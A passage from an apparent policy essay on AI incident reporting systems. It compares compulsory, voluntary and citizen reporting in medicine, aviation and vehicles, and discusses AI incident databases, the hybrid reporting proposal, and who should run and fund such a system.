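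*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) cites an analysis of medical errors in New York that compares compulsory and voluntary reporting. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from New York over a similar period. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system concentrated on deaths and other severe harm. Even so, it is hard to believe that New York's hospitals had only 176 such cases.

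The most admired voluntary system is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report mistakes and dangerous situations. It was created partly in response to a missed warning. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

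NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the airlines. Wei and Heim consider this separation a main reason people trust it. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator can't normally use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. No good estimate exists of what share of all aviation mistakes they represent, but one study found that the regulator's separate system for wildlife strikes captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. That system received reports from at least ten sources besides its main one.

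Aviation's reporting model doesn't transfer easily to other industries. NASA runs a similar system for the railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt it would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share information. Aviation's reporters are also trained professionals, whereas a chatbot can harm someone who has never thought about how it works.

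Drivers who complain about their vehicles are in a position much closer to the patient's. They can report a problem with a car, tyre or child seat to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which uses the complaints to open investigations and can order recalls. The agency has missed important signals. In 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm reported 21 failures of Firestone tyres to the agency, but it didn't open an investigation until 2000, shortly before a huge recall.

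The agency may have once missed many crashes involving driver-assistance systems. According to Dixon and Frase, it investigated 42 crashes that probably involved such systems between 2016 and 2021. It then ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and recorded 522 in less than two years. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because investigating a crash takes more work than recording one, and more cars had the technology by then. But the agency would have struggled to find most of the 522 by waiting for drivers to complain.

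Even a clear pattern of reports may not settle whether a product is defective. Wei and Heim describe car makers that denied defects and gave the agency confusing answers. One of them later recalled its vehicles for the problem the agency had identified.

### Databases built from the news

AI has public incident databases, but they serve a different purpose. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and staff and volunteer editors review it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the editors group reports of the same event and decide whether it meets their definition of an incident. That definition covers "alleged" harm, so an entry isn't proof that an AI caused harm. When analysts add a technical cause to an entry, they can mark it as known or potential.

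Submissions are mostly published accounts such as news stories. In September 2026 the database added the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient whose AI-written medical record contained the false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Her case is very similar to the patient's, except that the Australian broadcaster ABC had reported hers a month earlier. A patient whom no journalist has interviewed would find it much harder to get an entry.

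The OECD's AI incidents monitor depends on journalists even more directly. The OECD launched it in 2023 to search the web for news reports of AI incidents and classify them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it looks for reports in reputable media. Using reputable sources gives some protection against invented stories, and the monitor can scan far more news than a team of volunteers can. But it can't include harm that no news outlet has reported.

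Neither database can show how often a product fails. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026, up from just over 750 incidents two years earlier. The rise could mean that AI fails more often, more people use it, or more journalists write about it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many people used each system, and news stories rarely include that number.

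Incidents are hard to count. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could count it as one incident or as one per family. For repeated failures, they have proposed recording "variants", which involve the same system and cause as a known incident and result in similar harm. This would help readers find similar cases, but it wouldn't show how many cases never reached the news.

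The databases are most useful for finding out what *can* go wrong. A hospital that reads about Green's case might check whether its own software makes up drug use, then ask patients and doctors to report any errors they find. It could use its own reports to estimate how often such errors happen there.

### The hybrid proposal

Dixon and Frase's answer to the weakness of each kind of report is to combine them. Their paper, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, recommends three routes to an independent body outside the companies:

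- **Mandatory reports**, which organisations must file about certain incidents.
- **Voluntary reports**, which organisations and professionals can file about incidents that the law doesn't cover.
- **Citizen reports**, which the public, journalists and watchdogs can file.

If the garbled note put the patient in hospital, the software's supplier might have to report her injury. The hospital could voluntarily report the pharmacist's near miss, and the patient could report the double dose herself. All three reports would use the same basic categories, so an analyst could see that they concerned one product.

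The authors call the framework "federated", meaning that a central authority would set minimum requirements and different agencies would adapt them to their own fields. They favor this approach partly because American states had altered a common list of serious medical errors, which made the states' figures hard to compare. They also want an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, and suggest exploring automatic recorders like those in aircraft.

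The case for including all three routes is convincing. Compulsory reports bring in cases that companies would prefer to keep quiet, but only if the law covers them. Voluntary and citizen reports can reveal new kinds of harm, though their number is unpredictable. The proposal doesn't specify how officials would weigh a company's detailed file against a two-line complaint from a member of the public, or which incidents companies would have to report.

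In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would limit compulsory reports at first to narrowly defined, severe events and use voluntary reports for milder harms. They warn that broad or vague reporting duties could swamp the system with poor reports. Their proposal fits the evidence from other industries and would still let the public report milder harms.

California, New York and Illinois have adopted only part of such a hybrid system, because their public reporting channels are as narrow as their mandatory ones. A full hybrid would let the public report much more than companies have to.

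Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their errors. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The patient made no error and has no fine to fear, so she could complain directly to a regulator. A doctor who signed the note without reading it would probably be more candid with a body that couldn't punish her.

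### Who should run it, and who should pay

Each possible administrator lacks something that another one has.

| Administrator | Independence | Access to data | Funding | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Low, since it would judge its own product | Its own logs, users and updates | Its own revenue | Can fix or withdraw the system, but can also ignore the reports |
| Deployer, such as a hospital | Moderate, since it chose the product but can replace it | Its own records, but not the model | Its existing budget | Can warn staff, restrict use and press the supplier |
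| Government | Fairly high, but open to political pressure | Reports, plus any records the law lets it demand | Public money, often scarce | Can investigate, and a regulator may be able to order changes |
| Nonprofit | High from the company, less so from its donors | Usually only the reports | Grants and donations | Can publish, campaign and support lawsuits |

A company has the best data and can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But Dai and colleagues warn that a company could also choose a convenient scope, ignore the results or keep them secret. They contrast the withdrawal with accounts on Reddit of people who developed "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts drew no comparable public response from OpenAI at the time. The problem was harder to fix, but the researchers also suspect that individual stories put less pressure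 on the company than a visible wave of complaints would have.

Deployers have an advantage because people already complain to them. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had reported product problems had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. A hospital would therefore probably receive far more complaints about the note-taking software than a government website would. But one hospital may see only two or three cases of a fault that is obvious across forty hospitals.

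Nonprofits have shown they can collect evidence from people the companies haven't consulted. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to gather reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the reports, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. A similar project, FairFare, collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers and, according to Dai and colleagues, influenced legislation.

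Such projects often struggle to last. UberCheats, a browser extension praised for helping drivers check their pay, no longer exists. A project that depends on a three-year grant may end before a slow pattern shows up.

Governments can keep a reporting system going for decades, but they don't always fund it properly. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They argue that collecting reports costs less than licensing or auditing every AI system, which is probably true, though reading the reports still takes staff time. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite complaints that would make its own work look bad.

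It would probably be best to have a public body without the power to punish, like NASA in aviation, collect and analyse the reports. Hospitals, banks and AI companies would forward the complaints they receive, and a regulator would investigate when the analysis showed a possible problem. The law would need to let the public body ask companies how many people used a system and roughly who they were, because a surplus of reports is weak evidence without those figures. The body could also find the right recipient for a report from a patient who doesn't know what software her doctor used, which FLARE-AI can't do without a model's name. The US Coast Guard already runs a single contact point that forwards reports of pollution and railway accidents to the appropriate agencies.

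The government could pay for this with a small levy on large AI developers, set by law so that no company could threaten to withdraw its share. Ordinary taxation would make the body more independent of the industry but leave it exposed to budget cuts.

The public body would also have to decide what to publish. Anyone can search VAERS reports, and opponents of vaccination have long presented unverified reports of deaths as proof that vaccines kill, according to The Washington Informer. A rival company or a political group could misuse AI complaints in the same way. But keeping the complaints secret would prevent outside researchers from finding patterns in them, as academics did with the bank complaints. The body could publish totals, the number of people exposed and the results of its investigations, and give vetted researchers access to the individual reports with names and medical details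 removed.
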